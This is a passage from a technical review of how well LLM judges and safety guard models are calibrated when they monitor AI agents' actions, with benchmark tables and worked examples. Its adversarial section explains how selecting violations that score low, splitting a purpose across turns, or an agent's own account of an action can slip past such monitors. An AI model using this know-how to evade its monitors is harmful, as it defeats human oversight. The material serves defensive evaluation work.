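| 0.75 (default) | 22% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 21% |

A gate that stopped 21% or 30% of an agent's harmless actions would be unusable. Grading whole responses differs from spotting a dangerous command and may be harder, so these rates may not carry over, but they are the best published indication of how the model does on this kind of judgement. At a threshold of 0.5, Decision-1 passed about as many good responses as four GPT models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but caught 69% of the failing ones, compared with 75% to 78% for the GPT models. It therefore discriminated somewhat worse than the larger models at a roughly equal false-alarm rate. However, it took 0.59 seconds per check, compared with 2.1 to 9.0 for the chat models, and cost $0.12 per 1,000 checks, compared with $0.70 to $34.39.

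Kim and Qardahji warn that the probability "isn't the chance that the verdict is right". Of 241 verdicts with a score within 0.15 of the default threshold of 0.75, 51% were right, compared with 74% of the others. A perfectly calibrated model would do about as badly near the threshold. For example, a response with a 70% chance of being good fails, and that verdict is wrong 70% of the time. The 74% is more worrying. A calibrated model is right at least 90% of the time when it scores a response above 0.9, and at least 75% of the time when it scores one below 0.25. So either a fair number of the other scores lay between 0.25 and 0.6, or the model was overconfident.

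Microsoft advises developers to test the model and their thresholds on examples from their own use, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move*. Developers may have to repeat these tests often. On November 18, 2026, Microsoft (2026) released Decision-1.1, which is built on a different base model, Google's Gemma 4, and which Microsoft claims is better calibrated. A threshold that suited the October model may give quite different miss and false-alarm rates on Decision-1.1.

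## How well judges' confidence matches their accuracy across tasks and domains

Most judges are overconfident, and how overconfident they are depends heavily on what they are judging. One guard model, a judge trained to detect harmful content, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9% on one data set and 68% on another. A single published calibration figure is therefore a poor guide to the same judge's calibration on other data.

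Most published figures describe a judge's confidence in its verdict, which can look well calibrated even when its violation scores are not. But with two possible verdicts, badly calibrated confidence does show that the violation scores are badly calibrated, because well-calibrated scores always give well-calibrated confidence.

### Overconfidence in general-purpose judges

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five language models, including GPT-4, to answer questions and state their confidence. The models mostly gave multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and on a set of mathematics problems they were right far less often than their stated confidence implied. Better prompts could substantially reduce the expected calibration error (ECE), but the models were still poor at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

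Those models are long out of date, but later ones behaved similarly as judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The judge picks the better answer and states its confidence from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues also measured confidence as the share of ten repeated runs that agreed and, for some models, as the probability of the answer token.

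| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 13.0% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 34.5% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 64.6% |

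(The accuracy column is for the runs with stated confidence.)

For 13 of the 14 judges, accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence sum to between 82% and 95%. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, that sum equals its average confidence. So it seems that nearly all the judges stated an average confidence of about 90%, whether their accuracy was 77% or 27%. In that case, ECE mostly measures how often a judge is wrong, and a more accurate judge gets a lower ECE even if its confidence is no better at separating its correct judgments from its wrong ones.

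The largest gaps call for some caution because four judges scored 42% or less on a choice between two answers, where a coin toss would get 50%. Tian and colleagues do not explain these low scores. If they counted unusable replies as errors, for example, the gaps for the weakest judges are partly an artefact. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 don't have this problem, and their ECEs were 26% and 18%.

Running each judge ten times worsened the calibration of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their accuracy did not change, but their measured confidence rose because they usually gave the same verdict every time. DeepSeek-R1 benefited, with accuracy rising to 85.4%.

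Tian and colleagues argue that ECE pays too little attention to the most confident verdicts, which are the ones that software accepts without review. They propose the TH-Score:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,a - 0.5} - 1\right) \times c$$

Here $c$ is the percentage of verdicts with confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale, and $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts. The score is zero if half of those verdicts are right, and it rises with both $a$ and $c$.

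This is a useful summary for someone filtering training data, but less so for automatic intervention. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts fell in the range and 83% of them were right. For R1-Distill-Llama, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 59% and 71%. Their published TH-Scores are almost the same, 7.55 and 7.01. But the errors in that range make up 6% of all GPT-4.1's verdicts and 17% of all R1-Distill-Llama's, nearly three times as many. (The published scores are half what the formula gives, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and the paper gives several other models two different scores.)

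Combining judges reduced the overconfidence. In Tian and colleagues' method, one language model reads the verdicts and written reasons of several judges, then gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B in that role, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 11.8% to 6.4%. A majority vote gave 80.0% accuracy and 10.8% ECE, so reading the reasons helped more than counting the votes.

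How well the method works depends on which model does the reading. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority 46 times and was right 34 times. GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right 6 times, which left its accuracy at 49.7% and its ECE at 44.1%. The method also needs one call to each judge plus one further call, so it is better suited to doubtful cases than to checks before every action.

### Graders with low calibration error that rarely spot their own mistakes

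Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, studied a task closer to a policy check. Given a question, the judge decides whether a student's answer satisfies one item from a marking scheme. They tested seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on long chemistry answers from the RiceChem data set and short science answers from the SciEntsBank and Beetle data sets.

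The best-calibrated model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when it stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Data set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for right against wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 75.1% | 9.3% | 0.69 |
| SciEntsBank | 79.1% | 8.1% | 0.66 |
| Beetle | 74.2% | 12.5% | 0.66 |

The AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and values of 0.66 to 0.69 are only modestly better than chance. The ECE is still low because most of the model's confidence values lay between 0.7 and 0.9, close to its overall accuracy. The model is therefore a milder case of the constant judge, which reports the same confidence for every verdict.

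The weak ranking limits how much the software can decide alone. If at most 5% of the automatic verdicts are allowed to be wrong, GPT-OSS-120B could handle 11.5% of the SciEntsBank answers, and no model could handle more than 19.5% of any data set. A grader with an ECE of 8% would therefore still send most answers to a person.

Whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better depends on the measure. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 16.6% across all models and data sets, compared with 23.5% for token probabilities. Among the larger models, however, token probabilities were slightly better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones on two of the three data sets. This is consistent with Chegini and colleagues' finding that token probabilities catch more unsafe texts at a strict threshold. Operators may prefer stated confidence if they need to read the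 score as a probability, but not necessarily if they only need a cut-off.

Changing the model also affected calibration differently across datasets. Larger models had a lower ECE than smaller ones on average (14.2% against 19.7% for stated confidence), but the difference on RiceChem was only 1.2 points. The version of Qwen3-80B that reasons at length had a lower ECE than the version that answers directly on RiceChem (14.2% against 19.7%), but a higher one on Beetle (19.8% against 13.2%). An operator who switched on reasoning after testing it on RiceChem's long answers would have made calibration worse on Beetle's short ones.

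### Guard models on ordinary content

Guard models have narrower training than general judges, but they were still poorly calibrated on the task they were built for in the first large test, which Liu and colleagues posted in October 2024. They ran nine guards on 12 public data sets of user requests and model responses. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Most confidence values were above 90%, whether the guard was right or wrong.

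The averages hide very large differences between data sets. The table gives the ECE of three guards on four of the seven sets of requests.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | XSTest | HarmBench | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 29.6% | 20.5% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9% | 33.4% | 13.9% | 8.8% | 16.1% |
| WildGuard | 33.8% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 14.4% |

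Llama Guard was the best-calibrated guard on OpenAI Moderation but the worst on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its ECE on HarmBench was 68%, which means it confidently mislabelled at least two-thirds of the requests if its confidence was as high there as elsewhere. WildGuard was well calibrated on HarmBench but the worst on OpenAI Moderation. An operator who picks the guard with the better average calibration could therefore easily get the one that is worse calibrated on their own traffic.

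Calibration was no more stable when guards judged responses. HarmBench's Llama 2-based guard had an ECE of 15.1% on responses from HarmBench and 52.5% on responses from WildGuardMix, another public dataset.

Newer guards still vary this much. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard, which works differently from the rest. Most guards read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The difference gives the score:

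$$s = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad \text{violation score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The idea is that a guard that has to account for the whole text can't base its verdict on one alarming phrase. The test covered seven data sets that Lek and colleagues kept out of LLaDA-Guard's training:

| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Ranking quality (AUPRC) | Log loss |
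|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% | 92.7 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% | 87.3 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% | 92.7 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% | 84.1 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% | 94.1 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% | 81.4 | 0.63 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones, with 100 as the maximum. Qwen3Guard had the highest AUPRC but the second-worst calibration in the table. All six guards had their lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on the same data set, XSTest-Response. Even the worst guard's ECE there (3.3%) was far below the best guard's ECE on its hardest data set (16.0%), so the data mattered more than the choice of guard.

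Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all texts that a guard misclassified with more than 90% confidence. No sensible threshold catches these errors. The rate was low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard.

Log loss leads to a similar conclusion because it penalises confident errors heavily. An unsafe text adds 2.3 to the total loss if the guard scores it 0.1, and 6.9 if the score is 0.001. Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times Qwen3Guard's, so it is often nearly certain when it is wrong. An operator choosing by ECE alone would have missed this, because Llama Guard 4 has the lower ECE.

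One of the seven data sets, PHTest, contains only harmless requests, many with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 passed 95% of these, LLaDA-Guard 88%, WildGuard 77% and Granite Guardian 2B only 28%. Granite's ECE on this set was 65%, so it was usually confident in its false alarms. This weakness is a concern for agent monitoring because software agents use words like "kill" and "destroy" in routine commands, though PHTest contains no such commands.

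It would be natural to conclude that guards have improved, since the best average ECE fell from 14.4% on requests in 2024 to 8.8% in 2026. The data don't support this. Both studies tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on four of the same public data sets, and got very different results for the same guards:

| Data set | WildGuard, 2024 study | WildGuard, 2026 study | Llama Guard 3, 2024 study | Llama Guard 3, 2026 study |
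|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% | 32.3% | 26.6% |

WildGuard's average ECE on these sets fell from 20% to 11%, although the guard had not changed. The researchers must have run the guards or computed ECE differently. The discrepancy is even larger for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8%, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report 4.5% in *UNIGUARD*. Lek and colleagues used the guard's "strict" setting, which may explain part of the gap. Comparing ECEs within one study is reasonably safe, but they should not be compared across papers.

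### The effect of who wrote the response and what the user asked

Calibration also depends on which model produced the text being judged. Liu and colleagues grouped a set of responses by the model that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9% on Qwen's responses to 37% on Koala's. For a HarmBench guard built on Mistral, it ranged from 3% on Qwen's to 30% on Solar's. The prompts were adversarial and some groups were small, so the exact figures may not hold for ordinary use.

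Liu and colleagues suspect that some guards' calibration varies with the model they judge because developers trained them on the output of too few models. That can't be the whole explanation, because WildGuard's training data came from a varied set of models and its expected calibration error (ECE) still differed by a factor of four across the models it judged. Upgrading the agent can therefore worsen the judge's calibration even if the operator doesn't change the judge.

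A low expected calibration error (ECE) did not guarantee a useful guard model. Llama Guard had both its lowest ECE (10.5%) and its lowest F1 (44.4 out of 100) on responses from Llama 2.

These errors occur partly because guard models asked to judge a response often judge the request instead. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a blank, which is safe whatever the request, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 63% after harmless requests and 16% after harmful ones.

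Lek and colleagues tested the same weakness with real text. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe request raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rise was below 1 point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging requests and responses, so the remedy may be fairly simple. An agent monitor with this fault would stop an agent that was handling a suspicious request correctly.

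### What a new domain does to a fixed threshold

Pham and colleagues tested guards on material much closer to an agent's work. ATBench contains records of long agent runs, including their tool calls. PolicyGuardBench pairs a record of an agent run with a written policy, and the guard must classify whether the agent broke the policy. DynaBench also supplies a policy with each case, but its cases are other kinds of interactions. Each cell gives F1 followed by ECE.

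| Guard | Training material | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Requests and responses | 9.8 / 49.2% | 4.3 / 41.4% | 56.7 / 39.5% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent runs | 71.1 / 33.6% | 60.6 / 46.3% | 65.9 / 44.7% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 / 45.0% | 87.6 / 15.2% | 72.0 / 8.2% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Five forms of each case | 66.4 / 7.9% | 64.8 / 10.0% | 74.9 / 5.9% |

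Pham and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2% to 9% for Qwen3Guard on ordinary requests and responses, but 49% on agent runs, where it missed nearly all the violations. The same team made both measurements, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the gap. AgentDoG, which its developers trained for agent runs, had the best F1 on them but still had an ECE of 34%.

Pham and colleagues built their own guard, UniGuard, by training Qwen3Guard to give the same verdict on every version of a safety case. They rewrote each of 1,000 cases as a request, a response (where the source had one), a conversation, an agent run and a run with several agents. Training also penalizes the guard when its confidence on one version differs from the probability it gives the correct label across the other versions, with overconfidence weighted twice as heavily as underconfidence.

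Pham and colleagues used this guard to test whether a confidence threshold chosen in one domain still works in another. The software accepts a verdict if the confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. They chose the threshold on held-out cases from their own data set, requiring the guard to decide at least 80% of them. They then applied it unchanged to the three benchmarks, and repeated the procedure for a version of UniGuard trained without the confidence penalty.

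| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided, with the penalty | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| Cases decided, without it | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| F1 on decided cases, with the penalty | 75.0 | 67.2 | 82.3 |
| F1 on decided cases, without it | 87.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |

With the same threshold throughout, an operator who planned for 2,000 reviews per 10,000 cases would have had 5,800 to 6,600 with the uncalibrated version and 2,200 to 2,700 with the calibrated one.

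The uncalibrated version made better decisions on the cases it kept, as expected if it kept only the easy ones. Pham and colleagues do not compare the two versions at equal coverage, so it is unclear which ranks cases better. The experiment does show that the uncalibrated version's review workload was unpredictable. Here the shift produced too many reviews, but if confidence had risen on the new material, the guard would have decided more cases than planned, with nobody checking the extra ones.

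A change in the base rate can have a similar effect even if the judge reads the new material perfectly well. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A violation score of 0.9 then means that the text is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If only 1% of texts are violations, the true probability is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 9}{0.01 \times 9 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.08$$

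The ranking of cases is unchanged, so the operator can still find a workable threshold. But a score of 0.9 now corresponds to an 8% risk of a violation, and if the threshold was chosen on a benchmark where half the cases are violations, most of the actions stopped will be harmless.

### Different industries under the same judge

The subject matter alone can change how well a judge performs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and human annotators use the same instructions to score 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents, about half in retail and half in telecoms. The scores are quality ratings, so the study measures the models' agreement with people rather than ECE.

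The gaps between the judges and the annotators were widest on safety, which measured how safely the agent handled irreversible actions. For telecoms conversations, the study's reference annotator gave an average score of 0.99, while GPT-4.1 gave 0.20 and GPT-5 gave 0.19. For retail, the annotator's average was 0.69, while GPT-4.1 gave 0.51 and GPT-5 gave 0.43. The other two annotators also gave telecoms conversations much higher scores than the judges did.

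Singh and colleagues trace part of the problem to cases such as a locked SIM card, where the agent should transfer the customer to a person. The judges sometimes credited the agent for the handoff and sometimes marked it down for leaving the task unfinished. The instructions did not specify how to score these cases, which were more common in telecoms.

Rescaling the judges' scores might work in retail but probably not in telecoms. Across ten measures of quality, GPT-4.1's average scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the annotator's in retail and 0.30 in telecoms. For GPT-5, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.59. Correlations based on ten points are rough estimates, but the difference for GPT-4.1 is large. In telecoms, GPT-4.1 and the annotator gave high scores to different aspects of the service, which rescaling can't correct.

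### Few measurements on agents' actions

Few researchers have measured how well a judge's score is calibrated on individual agent actions. The tests by Pham and colleagues come close, but in ATBench the guard reads the record of a complete run, whereas a judge that controls an agent has to score an action before it happens. Pham and colleagues also ran two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the three benchmarks. They could not compute ECE for these models because the interfaces did not return token probabilities, so the study has calibration figures only for small open guards.

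Most recent work on agents concerns the agent's confidence in itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 41.9%. Training it on the outcomes of its own attempts reduced this to about 11.5%. Training it only to state its confidence in the right format gave an ECE of 42.9%, so the improvement came from training on outcomes. That training also lowered the agent's average confidence from 0.48 to 0.16, which suggests it mainly learned how rarely it succeeded.

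*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence should be estimated from every step of a run, because existing methods usually use only the last one. This kind of self-assessment cannot replace a judge, because an agent may correctly expect to succeed at a task that the policy forbids.

Lin and colleagues point out that even if a judge were calibrated on single actions, its scores would not show how likely a whole run is to contain a violation. Suppose that 1% of actions are violations and a judge scores every action 0.01, which is perfectly calibrated. With these same scores, 63% of 100-action runs would contain a violation if violations occurred independently, but only 1% would if every bad run consisted entirely of violations.

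### Limits set by human labels

Every ECE compares a judge with labels, and the labels contain errors too. In the voice-agent study, three annotators counted how many turns the agent needed to recover from an error. Their averages for one group of about 40 telecoms conversations were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns, and they may well have disagreed more about individual conversations. They agreed much more closely on whether the agent had got key details right. A judge calibrated to one annotator's count of recovery turns would look badly calibrated when measured against another's.

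Random mistakes in the labels make even a perfect judge look wrong. Let $q$ be the true probability that an action is a violation, and suppose annotators mislabel a share $\varepsilon$ of all actions, regardless of type. The share of such actions that carry a "violation" label is then

$$q(1 - \varepsilon) + (1 - q)\varepsilon = q + \varepsilon(1 - 2q)$$

If 5% of labels are wrong, actions that a perfectly calibrated judge scores 0.02 are labeled violations 6.8% of the time, and those it scores 0.95 are labeled violations 90.5% of the time. The judge therefore appears overconfident at both ends of the scale. If nearly all actions are harmless, its measured ECE will be close to 5%, so differences of a few percentage points between good judges may not reflect real differences in calibration.

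Annotation errors matter more when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are violations and annotators mislabel 2% of the violations and 2% of the harmless actions. They label 98 violations correctly, but they also label 198 harmless actions as violations. About two-thirds of the actions labeled as violations are then harmless, and a judge that correctly passes them is scored as having missed violations.

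Some disagreement arises because the policy allows more than one reading, not because anyone made a mistake. Suppose 70% of qualified people would call a certain kind of action a violation, so a judge could sensibly score it 0.7. If the test set records the majority view of three annotators, 78% of such actions will be labeled "violation", and the judge will look underconfident by 8 points. With a very large panel, the label would always be "violation" and the gap would be 30 points.

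Policy differences probably account for some of the variation in calibration among guard models too. Each public data set and each guard has its own definition of unsafe content. WildGuard's ECE of 34% on OpenAI Moderation may come from poor confidence estimates, or from high confidence in answers that follow a different definition. The published figures do not separate these two causes. In either case, operators need labels that follow their own policies.

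Errors that the judge and the annotators share instead make the ECE look better than it should, because when both overlook the same kind of violation, the judge's low scores match the labels. This is a particular risk when a language model produces or pre-fills the labels.

If two people label the same actions independently, their disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how often the labels are wrong. When each person makes random mistakes on a share $\varepsilon$ of actions, they will disagree on $2\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)$ of them, so disagreement on 9.5% of actions suggests an error rate of about 5%. Mistakes that both people make for the same reason don't show up as disagreement, so the true error rate may be higher.

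## What happens to calibration under adversarial pressure

A calibration test measures a judge on a particular set of inputs. For example, it might find that 1 in 1,000 of the actions the judge scores 0.001 in one stream of traffic is a violation. Someone who wants a violation to get through can choose one that the judge scores low. The share of violations among low-scoring actions then rises, even though the judge scores every action exactly as before.

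### How selection breaks a calibrated score

Suppose a judge gives only two scores, 0.001 and 0.80, and is perfectly calibrated on 10,100 ordinary actions. An adversary then adds 190 violations, all chosen because they score 0.001. (The counts are invented.)

| | Violations among actions scored 0.001 | Violations among actions scored 0.80 | Miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
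| Ordinary traffic | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 11% | 0 |
| With the selected violations | 200 of 10,190 (2.0%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 71% | 1.8% |

An action scored 0.001 is now about twenty times as risky as its score implies. The operator would see no sign of this in the interventions, because the high scores mean what they did before and the false-alarm rate is still 0.2%. The expected calibration error (ECE) also looks excellent. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves that if a detector confidently misses $m$ attacks among $N$ inputs, those misses add at most $m/N$ to the ECE. Here that bound is 190/10,290, or 1.8%.

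The share of violations at a given score $s$ depends on three things:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid s) = \frac{\pi f_1(s)}{\pi f_1(s) + (1-\pi) f_0(s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate of violations, $f_1(s)$ is the share of violations that receive the score $s$, and $f_0(s)$ is the share of harmless actions that receive it. An adversary who sends more violations of the usual kind raises $\pi$. This multiplies the odds of a violation by the same factor at every score, so an operator who knows the new base rate can correct for it. An adversary who chooses violations that score low also changes $f_1$, and no single factor can then correct the odds at every score.

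*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a non-adversarial experiment that shows how much it matters whether the mix of inputs changes or the right answers do. The software accepts a classifier's answer only when the classifier is confident enough, and some user requests fall outside the classifier's scope. When 30% of requests were out of scope, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting for the exact new mix brought it back to 93.5%, but the software then accepted only 45.5% of cases. When the right answers changed while the inputs looked the same, reweighting could not correct for the change. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91% but roughly halved the share of cases accepted. At 10%, the recalibrated system accepted nothing. Software that receives only the score faces a similar problem when someone has selected violations that score low.

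An adversary doesn't need to see a judge's scores to disrupt its calibration, since unusual wording may be enough. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) trained a small classifier to sort ordinary prompts by type of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on other ordinary prompts and 59.1% on adversarial rewrites that kept the same underlying task.

Adversarial pressure on an agent's judge can come from a hostile user, from hostile text that the agent reads while working for an honest user, or from the agent itself, if its account of an action sways the judge. Most published tests concern hostile users of chatbots. A few cover hostile text, and the tests of how agents' accounts affect the judge use ordinary messages rather than deceptive ones.

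### A guard with a high F1 score and a high ECE

Liu and colleagues, whose tests on public data sets appeared earlier, also ran their guards on 602 adversarial requests and the responses that various models gave to them. Six of the guards can judge both:

| Guard | ECE on adversarial requests | ECE on the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 54.4% | 12.1% |
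| Llama Guard 3 | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| WildGuard | 34.9% | 13.1% |

On adversarial requests, the average ECE of these six guards was 51%, compared with 21% on the public data sets. On responses, it was 20%, compared with 22%, which is poor in both cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that adversarial requests differ more from normal text than the responses do. This is plausible because an attacker writes the request but can only influence the response. The attacker's weaker control over the response is also a reason to have a judge score an agent's action rather than the request behind it.

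WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on the same requests where its ECE was 34.9%. Both can be true because F1 depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, while ECE depends on how far the confidence is from the share of right verdicts. Overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the ECE, because it cannot add more than the share of wrong verdicts, and an F1 of 92.8% allows at most 13.4% wrong verdicts. At least 21.5 points must therefore come from right verdicts with too little confidence.

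An invented set of 1,000 harmful requests reproduces both figures:

- The guard flags 866 of them, each with a violation score of 0.75.
- It misses 134, each with a violation score of 0.01.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 866}{2 \times 866 + 134} = 0.928 \qquad \text{ECE} = 0.866 \times 0.25 + 0.134 \times 0.99 = 0.349$$

This guard catches 87% of the requests at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. An operator who had chosen the higher threshold to limit false alarms on ordinary traffic would get no protection, whatever the guard's F1 score. WildGuard's real scores were surely more spread out, but its average confidence in its correct verdicts cannot have been above about 75%.

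The original Llama Guard failed in a different way. Its ECE was 69.3%, which is possible only if at least 39% of its verdicts were wrong, because confidence in the likelier of two labels is never below 50%.

Liu and colleagues posted these results in October 2024, and the guards they tested are now old. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested newer ones on 1,445 prompts from 12 categories of attack. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 85.3% correctly and WildGuard 82.8%. These figures measure accuracy, which WildGuard's earlier result shows is a poor guide to calibration. Lek and colleagues found an ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, but on ordinary data. It is therefore still unclear how well calibrated the newer guards are under attack.

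### Judges near chance on the hard cases

In the invented example, moving the threshold could make WildGuard's scores usable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (posted March 2026) describes judges for which no threshold works.

In the study, researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both plainly and with several kinds of attack. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers selected 2,746 of these outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack. They compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard, JailJudge and a classifier from HarmBench.

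Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. With an AUROC near 0.5, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

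Adding judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. For some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges misjudged an output, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

It is easy to read too much into these results, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a chatbot under attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are refusals that a judge always gets right, and the judge is right on 55% of the other 1,000. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall but close to chance on those 1,000. The balancing does not explain the low AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

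The study can't give a miss rate for live traffic because it contains none of the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT passed. It can't give precision either, because the researchers chose the even split between harmful and harmless outputs, and harmful outputs are probably much rarer in live traffic. The study is more relevant to systems where a second judge reviews only the outputs a first judge has flagged. The second judge's AUROC on all traffic is a poor guide to its performance on those outputs.

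The unbalanced data also show selection in the opposite direction, toward falsely high scores. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs were harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round.) Some of the attacks searched for outputs that an automatic judge would score as harmful, and much of what they found was harmless text with a high score. In one comparison, the attack with the best reported success rate came last once the researchers corrected for these false positives. An adversary trying to get past an agent's judge would search for low scores instead, but the same selection effect would apply.

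Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm, since the human raters counted partial compliance with heavy disclaimers as harmful and a judge's own policy might not. The four judges are also small and fairly old, and none is a frontier model.

### Purposes spread over many turns

A hostile user can also split a request across several messages so that no single one reveals its purpose. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, August 2025) tested how well models identify the purpose of such conversations and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. Six models read 2,817 adversarial dialogues. For each dialogue, the model stated the user's real aim in one sentence and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 compared the sentence with a reference answer, using a cut-off that Kim and colleagues chose to match human labels on 300 cases.

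| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong when confidence is at least 0.90 | Wrong when confidence is at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 61.2% | 25.9% | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3% | 20.6% | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.9% | 27.9% | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 36.2% | 41.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 39.7% |

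The first three models were about equally accurate, but among answers given with at least 90% confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong half as often as the other two. Software that acted only on these confident answers would have done much better with Claude, which nobody could have predicted from accuracy alone.

The source of the dialogues mattered more than the model. Average accuracy was 81% on human-written dialogues and 24% on a software-generated set. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%. An operator who had tested a judge only on the human-written dialogues would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the generated ones. Length alone does not explain the difficulty, since longer conversations were, if anything, easier.

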